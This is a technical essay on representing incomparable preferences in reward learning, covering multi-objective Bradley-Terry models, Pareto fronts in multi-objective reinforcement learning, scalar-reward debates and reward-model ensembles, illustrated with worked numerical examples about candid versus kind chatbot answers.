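Drago and colleagues give the rater four possible answers: x is better, y is better, the two are indifferent, or they are incomparable. Their model, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, learns a reward vector from these answers. It gives each answer a score that depends on the differences between x and y on each objective. For two objectives, with differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, the scores are:

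- x better: (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2
- y better: −(Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: γ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The numbers α and β represent how readily the rater says "indifferent" and "incomparable" in general, and γ represents how strongly the rater reacts to conflict. With more objectives, the sum runs over all of them, and γ multiplies the distance between the list of differences and a list whose entries all equal their average. With only one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes Davidson's model of ties.

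A and B differ by (4, −4), so both preference scores are zero. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the "indifferent" score is 0.5 and the "incomparable" score is 0.5 × 8/√2 = 2.83. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.9, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.9/20.6, or 82%. The table gives the model's predictions for this pair and several others.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
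|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| A+ and B | 5% | 3% | 7% | 84% |
| A+ and A | 26% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| A and an exact copy | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (9, 6) and B | 71% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| D and B | 16% | 0% | 0% | 84% |

Improving A to A+ leaves it incomparable with B, as the small-improvement test requires. "Incomparable" becomes slightly more likely, because A+ is further from B in candour than A is. A single reward number could not produce this pattern.

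The results in the other rows are less satisfactory. For A+ and A, the most likely answer is "indifferent", although A+ is more candid and just as kind. This is partly due to the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, the rater would prefer A+ 62% of the time, but would still answer "incomparable" 30% of the time, even though the pair involves no conflict. The same thing happens when B is compared with the answer at (9, 6), which is seven points more candid and equally kind. The model measures how much the two differences vary in size, whereas a conflict requires them to have opposite signs.

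Drago and colleagues therefore look for values of γ that make "incomparable" the most likely answer when the objectives conflict strongly, but less likely than a preference for the dominant option when one option Pareto-dominates the other. With two objectives, any γ between 0 and about 0.71 works. With three, the range narrows to between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more, no value of γ meets both conditions.

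When β is zero and there are two objectives, the formulas make "x better" more likely than "incomparable" exactly when x has the higher weighted sum at every weight from 0.5 − γ/√2 to 0.5 + γ/√2. The model is therefore a noisy version of the unanimity rule, and γ sets the range of weights over which x must score higher. At the upper limit, a γ of 0.71, this range runs from 0 to 1, which is Pareto dominance. The γ of 0.5 in the table gives a range from about 0.15 to 0.85, which is why D does not clearly beat B. A γ of 0.14 would match the narrower range from 0.4 to 0.6.

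### What the four answers leave undetermined

Training the model is harder than training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The ordinary loss is convex in the difference between two rewards, so it has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model of the four answers can have a convex loss for every answer and also behave sensibly at the extremes.

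A line of pairs shows why. At one end x is far more candid and far less kind than y, in the middle they are equal, and at the other end x is far less candid and far kinder. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer at both ends, and "indifferent" in the middle. The loss for "incomparable" then levels off in both directions. A convex curve that does this must be flat, so the probability of "incomparable" would be the same everywhere. A similar argument makes the probabilities of the two preferences constant. The probability of "indifferent" would then be constant too, which contradicts the requirement that it be the most likely answer in the middle and disappear at the ends.

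As a result, training may stop at a local optimum. The error bound for such solutions contains a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink as the data set grows. Drago and colleagues show how to find the global optimum for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but the case of three objectives remains open. The theory assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features. Neural reward models have non-convex losses even with a single reward, so the result is a smaller obstacle for them than it sounds.

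A more serious limit is that even unlimited data would not fully determine the reward vector. The answers determine the total of the objectives for every pair, but they determine the conflict between objectives only in combination with γ. Suppose the rater's true γ is 0.5 and the developer fixes it at 1. The learner can make the same predictions by halving the gap between the two differences, so it learns that A and B differ by (2, −2) instead of (4, −4).

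This can change which answers dominate. D's true scores differ from B's by (18, −5). In the learned scores, the total of 13 stays the same but the gap shrinks from 23 to 11.5, so the difference becomes (12.25, 0.75) and D appears both more candid and kinder than B. Applying Pareto dominance to the learned scores would therefore rank a pair that the true scores leave incomparable, even though the fitted model still predicts the rater's four answers perfectly. A developer can avoid this by using the whole fitted model, including γ, to decide which pairs are incomparable.

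With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which, because the comparisons don't label them. With three or more, a continuous family of rotations also leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose answers have scores for candour, kindness and brevity, and two answers differ by (2, −1, −1). A rotation can turn this difference into roughly (0, 1.7, −1.7), which has the same total and the same spread. The learner therefore cannot tell whether the rater had in mind a gain in candour at the expense of kindness and brevity, or a gain in kindness at the expense of brevity.

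Drago and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation on a five-by-five grid. In the two-objective version, an agent was rewarded for reaching a target in the bottom-right corner and for staying near the top row. The three-objective version added a reward for keeping away from obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths. With two objectives, the learner recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant. With three, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two recovered rewards, and the recovered top-row reward also became positive at the target. The simulated expert answered according to the model itself, and the learner had the correct γ, so the experiment shows what the data can identify under ideal conditions. It does not test whether people answer as the model assumes.

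The developer must also choose the number of objectives in the model. Drago and colleagues suggest that an engineer will usually know which criteria matter, such as speed and safety for a car, and can tell the rater about them. Otherwise, the developer could fit models with different numbers of objectives and see which best predicts comparisons kept out of training. Accurate predictions would not show that the learned objectives match anything the rater would recognise.

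Finally, to get policies from the learned rewards, Drago and colleagues combine the rewards in weighted sums and find the best policy for each weighting. The policy that is best for equal weights is always correct, because the data determine the total. With two objectives, every policy found is best for some weighting of the true objectives, though the method may miss part of the true range. With three, weightings far from equal can produce policies that are only approximately Pareto optimal, and with more than three, the guarantee covers only weightings close to equal. The "incomparable" answers therefore help produce a set of policies, but each policy maximises a single number and so follows a complete ranking.

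### Letting raters keep several answers

Benavoli and colleagues describe another form of data, in which a rater sees a set of options and keeps as many as they like. A choice function records which options the rater keeps from each set. Shown A, A+ and B, the rater would keep A+ and B. If the rater also keeps both A and B when shown only those two, they must have dropped A from the larger set because of A+.

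To learn from such data, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person has several hidden utilities and model them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The distribution initially covers many possible curves for each utility, and the recorded choices raise the probability of the curves that fit them. In their example, the options are points on a line and the simulated person has two utilities. The option at 6.8 has utilities of 9.5 and 3.1, so it beats the option at 2.8, which has 7.3 and 1.8. The option at 5.2 has 9.1 and 8.9, so neither it nor the option at 6.8 beats the other, and the person keeps both. From 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovered the shapes of both curves.

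This method separates incomparability from the learner's uncertainty. With little data, the band of plausible curves is wide, and more choices narrow it. But when the two curves order a pair differently, more choices only make that difference clearer. The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model could do the same with a distribution over its parameters, but Drago and colleagues estimate a single best set of parameters.

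The Gaussian-process method also treats each utility separately, so a rotation would generally change its predictions. But it recovers each utility only up to an order-preserving transformation. The learned utilities show which of two answers ranks higher on each utility but not by how much, so a weighted sum of them has no fixed meaning. Policies that depend on such sums would need more information.

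Which options the person keeps also depends on the rule. Under one rule, the person keeps every option that no other option Pareto-dominates. Under the rule in the example, the person keeps the options that are best on at least one utility. The two rules agree about pairs but can differ about larger sets. Suppose the reader also sees E, a balanced answer at (5, 5). If the utilities are candour and kindness, the second rule rejects E, because A is more candid and B is kinder. But E has a higher weighted sum than either A or B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If the two utilities are instead the weighted sums at 0.4 and 0.6, E is best on both and is the only option kept. This supports Rabinowicz's view that each utility should represent an overall judgment rather than one aspect.

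When a rater keeps two answers, the data do not record why. The basic model assumes that no two options have equal utility, so it treats every kept pair as incomparable, even an answer and its exact copy. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a rater with one utility who keeps both options when the difference is too small to notice. Drago and colleagues use separate labels for indifference and incomparability, which distinguishes the two cases only if raters use the labels correctly.

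### Whether raters can tell the difference

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that comparison data can record incomparability. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Adding an "incomparable" button assumes that people can distinguish incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty, which Wang argues takes careful conceptual work. Developers could not expect this from a large population of raters. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but their answers would not represent everyone else's, and Wang thinks relying on them would lack democratic legitimacy.

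The research on deferral gives this objection some support. If people postpone choices because they are important, they may well press "incomparable" for the same reason. In the multi-objective model, β can account for a general tendency to overuse the label, but not for one that is stronger for some pairs than for others. If a rater pressed "incomparable" whenever a question was difficult, the model would learn to predict difficulty instead of incomparability.

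A developer can distinguish incomparability from indifference even if raters do not understand the difference. The developer can offer a single "no preference" button and apply the small-improvement test to the results. Ordinary raters can do this because they only need to compare A, B and A+ in pairs. If A and B were equal, A+ would get the same response against each. Even with the noisy numbers in the table, merging the two labels gives "no preference" a probability of 91% for A+ and B but only 58% for A+ and A.

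A pattern of choices can separate incomparability from equality, as the small-improvement test and the uneven noise in the forced-choice lemma show, but a single choice cannot. Wang's further claim that choices alone cannot clearly separate the two is therefore too strong. Drago and colleagues cite work by Efe Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid (2022) on how to tell indifference from indecisiveness in data on random choices. The main difficulty is that developers must collect comparisons in linked groups, with improvements that raters recognise as improvements. This is easier for chatbot answers than for holidays or careers, because a developer can correct one fault in an answer without changing the rest.

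The objection is harder to answer for uncertainty. A reader who believes candour has a correct weight, but doesn't know it, might guess a new weight each time. That reader would give the same answers as one who has no correct weight in mind, and would pass the small-improvement test in the same way. Developers could give raters more time or information and see whether their verdicts settle. For example, they could tell the reader whether the novelist plans to revise the manuscript or has already sent it to a publisher. If the reader then consistently prefers A, uncertainty about the facts probably explained the earlier answers, although Wang would point out that the reader might have formed a new preference. If the verdicts do not settle, the reader may have a real gap or may still be uncertain about how much candour matters, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which.

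## Multi-objective reinforcement learning and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a policy on a reward vector that a developer has already learned, such as one with a number for candour and another for kindness. Its methods differ mainly in who decides the trade-offs between objectives, and when.

### From a reward vector to a chosen policy

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for a multi-objective Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. After each action, a reward function returns a list of numbers, one per objective. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

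A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is also a list, containing the expected discounted total for each objective:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward vector after the first action, r₂ the one after the second, and so on. Suppose a chatbot replies to the novelist twice, its replies earn (4, 1) and (4, 2) for candour and kindness, and γ is 0.5. The conversation is worth (4 + 2, 1 + 1) = (6, 2), the same as answer A. If there is only one reply, the value of a policy is the average score vector of the answers it gives.

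The next step is to remove dominated policies. Always giving A is worth (6, 2), always giving A+ is worth (6.5, 2), and always giving B is worth (2, 6). A+ dominates A, so A is removed. Neither A+ nor B dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto front and remain incomparable at this stage.

A front can contain infinitely many policies, so programs often compute a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every utility function the user might have. A coverage set can omit policies that are incomparable with the ones it keeps. If the available policies are A, B and all random mixtures of the two, then A and B form a coverage set for weighted sums, because for any choice of weights at least one of them is best. This set omits the even mixture, worth (4, 4), which is incomparable with both. A user who maximises a weighted sum is no worse off without it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective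 Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that a user with some other increasing utility function can recover the mixture by randomising between members of the set, but that user has to know to look for it.

Finally, a person or a program selects one policy to run.

### Where the weights enter

Many developers choose a weight for each objective before training, then train an ordinary policy on the weighted sum. Wang's example is a self-driving car that scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights represent a defensible ethical judgment. Hayes and colleagues object that choosing weights in advance leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that other people should make, and that the engineers see only the results of the weights they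 try. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second compared policies from several utility functions, and some were better than the policies in the first study.

A developer can instead train one policy that takes the weights as an extra input, so the user can change them without retraining. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) is a recent example. At a weight of 0.5 on candour, such a policy should choose A+ over B, by 4.25 to 4, but at 0.45 it should choose B, by 4.2 to about 4.03. Each setting ranks every pair, so only the range of settings that the user would accept can represent the incomparability, and the policy cannot take a range as input.

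Weights can also be left until the final selection. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded total deaths, geographic differences in access and transport distances under each. Trade-off curves showed which policies were dominated, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But each policy still ranked patients by a single number, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Policymakers could regard two such policies as incomparable, but whichever one they chose would rank every pair of patients.

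A linear weight can represent either a trade-off between objectives or the agent's uncertainty about which single objective is the true one. Hayes and colleagues point out that the two problems have the same mathematical form. In the second case, a weight of 0.5 on candour would be a 50% belief that only candour matters, although no observation could ever confirm or refute that belief. A developer who stores only the weight cannot later tell which of the two it represented.

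### Why every policy on the front maximises a weighted sum

Even if nobody chooses any weights, a policy from the front behaves as if somebody had. The reason is geometric.

Suppose the chatbot picks a policy at random before each conversation, one with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The expected value of this mixture is p times the first policy's value plus 1 − p times the second's. Every point on the line between two achievable values is therefore achievable too, so the set of achievable values is convex. When there are finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks of fixed length. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) covers discounted returns, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in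 Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) covers long-run averages. In the long-run average setting, the corners correspond to policies that never randomise, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state.

Now take a Pareto-optimal policy with value v. No achievable point dominates v, so the achievable set does not overlap the region of points that do. Both are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap (with more than two objectives, a flat surface does the same). This line passes through v, with every achievable point on one side of it or on it. It has an equation of the form

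w₁ × candour + w₂ × kindness = c

and neither weight can be negative, because then a large enough gain on that objective would lead to a point that dominates v but lies on the wrong side of the line. So no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than v. For some convex sets, one of the weights might have to be zero, but because a polytope has flat sides, there is always a line with both weights positive.

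Conversely, a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights must be Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. Qiu and colleagues conclude that when policies may randomise, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the ones that maximise such a sum for some choice of positive weights.

A policy is often best under more than one set of weights. If A and B are the only answers, always giving A is best at every weight on candour from 0.5 upwards. Many policies can also be best under the same weights. At 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 4. Qiu and colleagues consider this a drawback of using weights to control a policy, because a user who wants A 70% of the time cannot specify that with any weight.

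### An answer that no weights select

The theorem depends on randomising. From here on, let E be a weaker balanced answer, at (3.9, 3.9) instead of (5, 5). E has a weighted sum of 3.9 at every weight. A scores at least 4 when the weight on candour is 0.5 or more, and B scores at least 4 when it is 0.5 or less, so E always scores lower than at least one of them. But neither A nor B dominates E, since E is kinder than A and more candid than B. If the chatbot has to give the same answer every time, E is therefore on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum selects it.

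If the chatbot may randomise, an even mixture of A and B has an average reward of (4, 4), which dominates E. This holds only on average, because half the novelists receive a harsh answer and half a soft one, and none receives a balanced answer.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a utility function to such a policy. Suppose a novelist's utility is the lower of the two scores. If the developer averages the scores before applying the utility function, the mixture has a utility of 4 and beats E, which has 3.9. If the developer averages the utilities of the individual answers instead, the mixture has a utility of only 2 and loses to E, because the lower score is 2 for both A and B. Hayes and colleagues recommend the second calculation when a single outcome matters to the user, as it does to a patient who is treated once. They also expect patients would object to a random choice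 of medicine. The second calculation also seems right for a novelist with one manuscript, so the mixture is a poor reason to discard E.

Other scoring rules can select E. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues favour, measures how far an option falls short of the best available score on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best available score here is 6 on both candour and kindness. A falls 4 short on kindness, B falls 4 short on candour, and E falls 2.1 short on each, so E wins with equal weights.

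This rule reaches more of the front than a weighted sum does, but it also produces a single number and so ranks every pair. With only A and B available, they tie at a shortfall of 4. When A+ replaces A, the best candour rises to 6.5 and B's shortfall grows to 4.5. The small improvement therefore breaks the tie in favour of A+, as it does with a weighted sum.

### What one choice reveals about the ranking

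A system can behave as if it had weights without having a complete ranking. Suppose it chooses A when offered A and B. That choice fits any weight on candour of at least 0.5. It then chooses B when offered A+ and B, and that choice fits any weight up to 8/17, or about 0.47. Each choice is Pareto optimal on its own menu, but no single weighting fits both. A system that left both pairs unranked and picked arbitrarily could make these choices. Weights inferred from its choice on one menu therefore do not determine how it ranks options across menus.

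The weights need not describe the system's rule either. Luo and Pappas prove that maximising any strictly increasing function of the objectives also leads to a policy on the front. For example, a chooser that maximises the product of the two average scores would mix A and B evenly, which fits only a weight of 1/2. Offered A+ and B, it would choose B about 47% of the time, which fits only a weight of 8/17, so the weight changes with the options even though the rule stays the same.

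For a chatbot, this reply is weaker than it appears, because the same policy answers every prompt. Suppose half of all prompts can be answered with A or B, and the other half with A+ or B. A policy that gives A to the first half and B to the second is worth (4, 4) on average. A policy that gives B to the first half and A+ to the second is worth (4.25, 4), so it dominates the first policy. It also dominates choosing at random for every prompt, which is worth (4.125, 4). A developer who wants the average over all prompts to be Pareto optimal therefore has to apply the same weighting to every prompt.

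The reader may still be right to refuse this. Going from the first policy to the second gives half the novelists B instead of A, and the other half A+ instead of B. The reader ranks neither pair, so no novelist gets a better answer in the reader's judgment, yet the average improves. This is an improvement only if one person's extra candour can make up for another's lost candour. If the developer judges each answer separately, the reply holds, and choosing arbitrarily from each menu is not a mistake.

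### Can a Pareto front identify incomparability?

Wang objects to Pareto optimisation for a different reason. A Pareto front does not show which of its members are incomparable. People clearly prefer preventing the Holocaust to having a piece of cake, but an algorithm that treats these as separate objectives will find both options Pareto optimal. A bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges are also both Pareto optimal, whether a consumer is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable. Wang concludes that Pareto optimality cannot distinguish incomparability from either indifference or a clear preference, and that no later step in multi-objective optimisation can do so.

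Pareto dominance indeed cannot reflect that lives matter more than cake, for the same reason that it cannot rank the very candid answer D above B. But the conclusion does not follow, because dominance is not the only way to build a front. Hayes and colleagues define the undominated set relative to a class of utility functions, and advise developers to find out what they can about the user's utility before deciding what to compute. If the class contains only utility functions that give candour a weight from 0.4 to 0.6, D always beats B, so B drops out of the set. Cake also drops out if no acceptable weighting favours it.

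A set of weights can also distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose one bundle has three apples and four oranges, and another has one apple and seven oranges. A consumer who always values an apple at one and a half oranges puts a weight of 0.6 on apples and 0.4 on oranges. Both bundles then score 3.4, so this consumer is indifferent. A second consumer accepts any weight on apples from 0.5 to 0.7. The second bundle scores higher at 0.5, by 4 to 3.5, and the first scores higher at 0.7, by 3.3 to 2.8, so this consumer finds them incomparable. If the first bundle gains a tenth of an apple, the first consumer prefers it, by 3.46 to 3.4. The second consumer still has no preference, because the second bundle still scores higher at 0.5. Both consumers have the same Pareto front, but a program that kept their weights could distinguish between them.

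Wang's conclusion does hold for a bare list of policies, which is often all that a user receives. A range of weights cannot represent indifference between different bundles, because two bundles that tie at two different weights must contain exactly the same fruit. Someone who is indifferent between two different bundles but finds others incomparable would need utilities that are not weighted sums. The Pareto front also does not determine the range, so someone has to specify it. Wang's remedy, an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, is one way to do so.

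### Is a scalar reward enough?

Whether scalar rewards suffice also depends on whether the aim is to produce one good policy or to represent a whole ranking. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This reward is a single number, which the paper says could represent weighted combinations of objectives.

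In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that no linear weighting favours policies in a concave part of the Pareto front, which is where E lies, and that a scalar cannot represent some utilities, such as lexical priority. They also argue that an agent that has learned about each component of the reward can adapt almost immediately when its goals change, while one that has seen only the total cannot easily do so. Silver and colleagues had described multi-objective learning as a specialised case, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one component.

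The argument from concave fronts is weaker when an agent may randomise and only averages matter, because the front then has no concave parts. The argument from changing goals does not depend on the front's shape, and it applies to the reader's case. If the reader later decides that kindness matters more, the developer can recompute the totals only if they stored both scores.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show exactly when a scalar reward can represent a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward for each step, together with a discount that may vary by step, reproduces such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth requires that putting the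 same step before two different histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

An incomplete ranking violates the first axiom, completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a scalar reward can express only goals that involve no incomparable values, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

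Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that scalar rewards cannot represent even some complete rankings. They define a multi-objective task as a rule that turns several rewards into a total ordering of policies, so no two policies are incomparable. They prove that a scalar reward can reproduce this ordering only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. For example, suppose the rule ranks policies by the lower of their two average scores. If policies A and B each have a lower score of 2, and an even mixture of them has a lower score of 4, the mixture ranks above both. But a scalar reward gives the mixture the average of its rewards for A and B, so it cannot rank the mixture above both.

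The dispute is mainly about what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate note that if a task only specifies which policy should be best, a scalar reward can express any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They require the reward to express the whole ordering of policies because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives examples between these two standards, in which several policies are acceptable. Bowling and colleagues describe one of these tasks, which accepts any policy that takes different actions in two states. No reward that depends only on the latest step can pick out exactly those policies.

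Silver and colleagues' proposal is about producing intelligent behaviour, so the weaker standard may be enough for them. It is not enough for recording the reader's judgments faithfully, because a reward that makes A the best answer meets that standard whether the reader preferred A to B or could not compare them.

### Who sets the weights in language-model training

Companies train language models for several goals at once, such as being accurate and avoiding harm. Wang cites as examples DeepSeek's R1 model and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. In both cases, Wang argues, training settles the trade-offs through scalarised rewards, so the finished model has no unresolved trade-offs to identify. Several methods keep the objectives separate for longer.

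**Safe RLHF**, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the weight with a limit. Raters compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons, then maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below the limit.

Suppose a developer wants as much candour as possible with an average kindness of at least 3, and the chatbot can give A+ or B. The best policy gives A+ three-quarters of the time, for an average candour of 5.375 and an average kindness of 3. Training finds this policy by maximising candour plus λ times kindness, raising λ when average kindness is too low and lowering it when average kindness is higher than necessary. λ settles at 1.125, because A+ and B then both score 8.75. This is equivalent to a weight of 8/17 on candour, which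 the developer never chose. Any minimum between 2 and 6 would lead to the same weight and change only how often the chatbot gives each answer.

Ranking policies by such a limit differs from ranking them by a weighted sum, even though the best policy maximises some weighted sum. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate the independence axiom, and the novelist's answers provide an example. With a limit of 3, always giving B is better than always giving A, because A is not kind enough. Mixing each of these policies evenly with B reverses the ranking, because B stays the same while the mixture of A and B is worth (4, 4), which meets the limit and is more candid than B.

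**Multi-objective direct preference optimisation**, which Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires the developer to choose the weights before training the language model. Ordinary direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The multi-objective version uses reward models for all the objectives but one, and adjusts the language model's training loss to account for the weighted difference between two answers' rewards on those objectives. Each choice of weights produces a separate model, so the developer must repeat the training to cover the front.

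The ideal result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(weighted sum / c)

where a larger constant c keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose A, A+ and B had equal original probabilities, the weights are equal, and c is 0.1. Choosing between A and B, the model gives each half the time. Choosing between A+ and B, it gives A+ 92% of the time. The even split might look like incomparability, but the model would also split evenly between A and an exact copy of A. Wang makes a related objection to using entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, to detect hard choices. Equality and uncertainty can produce even probabilities too.

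**Rewarded soups** (Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, 2023) lets users choose the reward weights after training. It fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. The result is a new model, which might score better or worse than a random choice between the copies. If one copy always gives A and another always gives B, a coin flip between them has an expected score of exactly (4, 4), but the convexity argument does not guarantee that score for the averaged model. The method relies on the copies, which start from the same model, staying similar enough for their averages to work well.

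**Rewards-in-Context**, by Rui Yang and colleagues (2024), is a reward-conditioned method. During fine-tuning, each prompt includes the scores that its answer received. The user can later write the desired scores into each prompt, but those scores may not be achievable. For example, a novelist might ask for (6, 6), which is better than any mixture of A+ and B.

| Method | The developer sets | The user sets | The trade-off is fixed |
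|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | a limit on average cost | nothing | during training |
| Multi-objective direct preference optimisation | the weights for each model | which model to use, if there are several | before each training run |
| Rewarded soups | the rewards | the proportions of the copies | after training |
| Rewards-in-Context | the scores in the training prompts | the scores to aim for | with each request |

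Later work has varied these designs. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) combines limits with direct training on comparisons, maximising one objective while keeping the others above thresholds. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Drago and colleagues, sorts other recent methods by how they obtain the trade-off. Mu and colleagues (2025) ask people for comparisons under a weighting that the learning agent provides. Astudillo and colleagues (2025) and Adikari and colleagues (2026) collect feedback on each objective separately, as Safe RLHF does. Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume that the person combines the objectives with hidden weights before answering. Drago and colleagues argue that all of these methods effectively reduce the task to single-objective problems, and so never need an "incomparable" answer.

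Methods that let the user set the trade-off leave the most room for incomparability, but they still require an exact value. A reader who would accept any weight on candour from 0.4 to 0.6 might enter 0.5, and the model would favour A+ over B. A developer could instead run the model at both ends of the range. If the options are A+ and B, the model should favour B at 0.4 and A+ at 0.6, and the system could show the reader both. If they are D and B, it should favour D at either weight, so the system could give only D.

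## Reward-model ensembles as sets of admissible utilities

A developer who wants to know whether one answer beats another at every acceptable weighting can train several reward models and compare their scores. Machine-learning researchers already train such groups, called ensembles, mostly to catch errors in any single model. An ensemble would be a multi-utility representation if each model represented one acceptable way to rank answers. Whether it works as one depends on why the models differ and how the developer handles their disagreements.

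### How developers build an ensemble

The simplest ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial values of the new parameters and the order of the training data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five models this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the seed of pretraining, the earlier and much more compute-intensive stage in which a language model learns from general text. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

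Other designs use fewer computing resources or vary the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure the uncertainty of reward models, lists ensembles whose members each learn from a random resample of the comparisons, and ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in small added parts. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put ten "heads" on one frozen model. Each head is a list of 2,048 numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score. Ten full models would have taken about 90 gigabytes of storage, and the shared version took less than 10. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads performed about as well as three separate models.

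In all these designs, the members estimate the same reward and differ by accident. A developer can also make them differ on purpose by training one model for each group of raters or by giving each model different weights on candour and kindness. Only an ensemble whose members differ on purpose is an obvious candidate for a set of admissible utilities.

### Combining the scores completes the ranking

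Researchers adopted ensembles to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps earning more reward from the learned model while its answers get worse by the standard that the model should capture. For this purpose they need one reward per answer, so they combine the members' scores. If r₁, …, r_k are the scores that k models give an answer, Coste and colleagues test three combinations:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
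- the worst case, which is the lowest of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty

A developer can also combine the reward models into a single model by averaging their parameters instead of their scores, as Alexandre Ramé and colleagues did in 2024. When the ensemble members are linear heads on a shared frozen model, the averaged head gives exactly the mean of their scores.

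Suppose an ensemble has two members, one with a weight of 0.4 on candour and one with 0.6. The first scores A at 3.6, B at 4.4 and A+ at 3.8. The second scores them at 4.4, 3.6 and 4.7.

| Combination | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Lowest score | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.92 | 3.92 | 4.15 |
| One model with the average weight | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

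In every row, A and B tie and A+ scores higher than B. The two members disagree about A+ and B, but none of the combined scores shows this. A different formula would not help, because any formula that gives each answer a single number ranks every pair.

A variance penalty can even overturn a verdict that all the members share. Both members score A+ above A, but they are slightly further apart on A+, with a variance of 0.2025 against 0.16. With λ = 10, A scores 2.4 and A+ scores 2.225, so the combined reward prefers the worse answer. The policy that Banerjee and colleagues derive has the same problem. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

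(its original probability) × exp(mean score / (β × variance))

where β is a positive constant. The mean divided by the variance is 25 for A and about 21 for A+, so if the two started out equally likely, the policy would give A more often.

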